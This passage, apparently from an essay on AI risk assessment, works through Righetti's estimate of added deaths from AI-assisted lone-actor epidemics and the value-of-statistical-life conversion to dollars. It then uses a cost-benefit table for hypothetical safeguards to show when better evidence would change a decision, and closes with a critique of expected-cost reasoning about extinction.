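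Righetti places his results on a grid adapted from the UK's National Risk Register, which sorts dangers into broad categories of likelihood and impact. If AI passed his thresholds, epidemics caused by lone actors would move into a more serious category. A twofold error might not change the category, but his 90% interval for the annual risk with AI, 0.15% to 12.75%, spans several categories.

Estimates can also show where better evidence would help most. Righetti thinks his evidence is strongest on how many people have relevant training and how severe epidemics are, and weakest on how many people would attempt an attack and whether the pathogen they chose would spread. His reviewers' typical uncertainty range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the annual chance of an epidemic, and a thousand for expected deaths.

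Brown and Cox point out that information has no value for a decision if no possible answer would change it. The most uncertain input is therefore not always the best one to study. If a safeguard is worth its cost at every plausible rate of attempts, studying that rate won't help anyone decide whether to adopt the safeguard. *Danger Zone*, an overview of methods for assessing terrorism risk, proposes combining analysts' initial probabilities with new warning signs, the available courses of action and an explicit statement of the losses from each outcome. Writing down the losses and options first makes it easier to see which uncertainties could change the decision.

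### From deaths to dollars

Righetti estimates that AI systems that pass his thresholds would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. To compare this with the cost of preventing it, he uses a US government figure of about $8.75 million per death, known as the value of a statistical life. The figure is based on what people will give up to reduce small risks. If a million people would each pay $8.75 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of dying, together they would pay $8.75 million to prevent one expected death. The conversion is then

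12,000 × $8.75 million = $105 billion a year

which he rounds to $100 billion. This is an average. In most years the loss would be zero, and in a year with an epidemic it could be trillions. It leaves out illness and economic damage, which would raise it. It also applies an American value to deaths all over the world, and a value based on incomes in poorer countries would be lower.

Righetti concludes that this meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His estimate meets the threshold for deaths if expected deaths count, but it is borderline for damage, since $100 billion is not "hundreds of billions". OpenAI's definition also appears to describe harm that happens, while his figure is a large harm multiplied by a small probability. A company that sets a threshold needs to say whether it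 applies to harm that happens or to expected harm.

His range for the added cost is $10 billion to $1 trillion a year. The table shows the net benefit of a hypothetical safeguard that would remove half of the added risk. The net benefit is half of the added cost minus the safeguard's price, for which the table uses three invented values.

| Annual price of the safeguard | Added cost of $10 billion | Added cost of $100 billion | Added cost of $1 trillion |
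|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | +$4 billion | +$49 billion | +$499 billion |
| $20 billion | −$15 billion | +$30 billion | +$480 billion |
| $200 billion | −$195 billion | −$150 billion | +$300 billion |

The cheapest safeguard is worth buying at any estimate in the range, so people who disagree by a factor of 100 about the risk can still agree to adopt it. The $20 billion safeguard is worth buying at the central estimate but not at the low one, so better evidence about the risk would help in deciding whether to adopt it. The most expensive safeguard is worth buying only near the top of the range.

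Someone who has to decide without better evidence should use the mean of the range rather than its middle value. If the logarithm of the added cost follows a bell curve, the mean is about $270 billion, and a safeguard that halves the risk is worth up to about $130 billion a year. That is more than twice the $50 billion implied by the central estimate, but too little to justify spending $200 billion. The top of the range may also be too low, since Righetti's own upper figure of 250,000 deaths would cost about $2.2 trillion at $8.75 million per death.

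The same method doesn't work for human extinction. At $8.75 million each, eight billion lives are worth $70,000 trillion, so even a one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction has an expected cost of $70 billion a year. The expected annual cost would be about $640,000 if the annual chance were 1 in 110 billion, Grilo's lowest positive result for armed conflict, and more than $20 trillion if it were 0.03%, the annual equivalent of Ord's figure for existential catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that some people also count everyone who might ever be born, which makes the loss so large that almost any probability seems to justify almost any policy. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.
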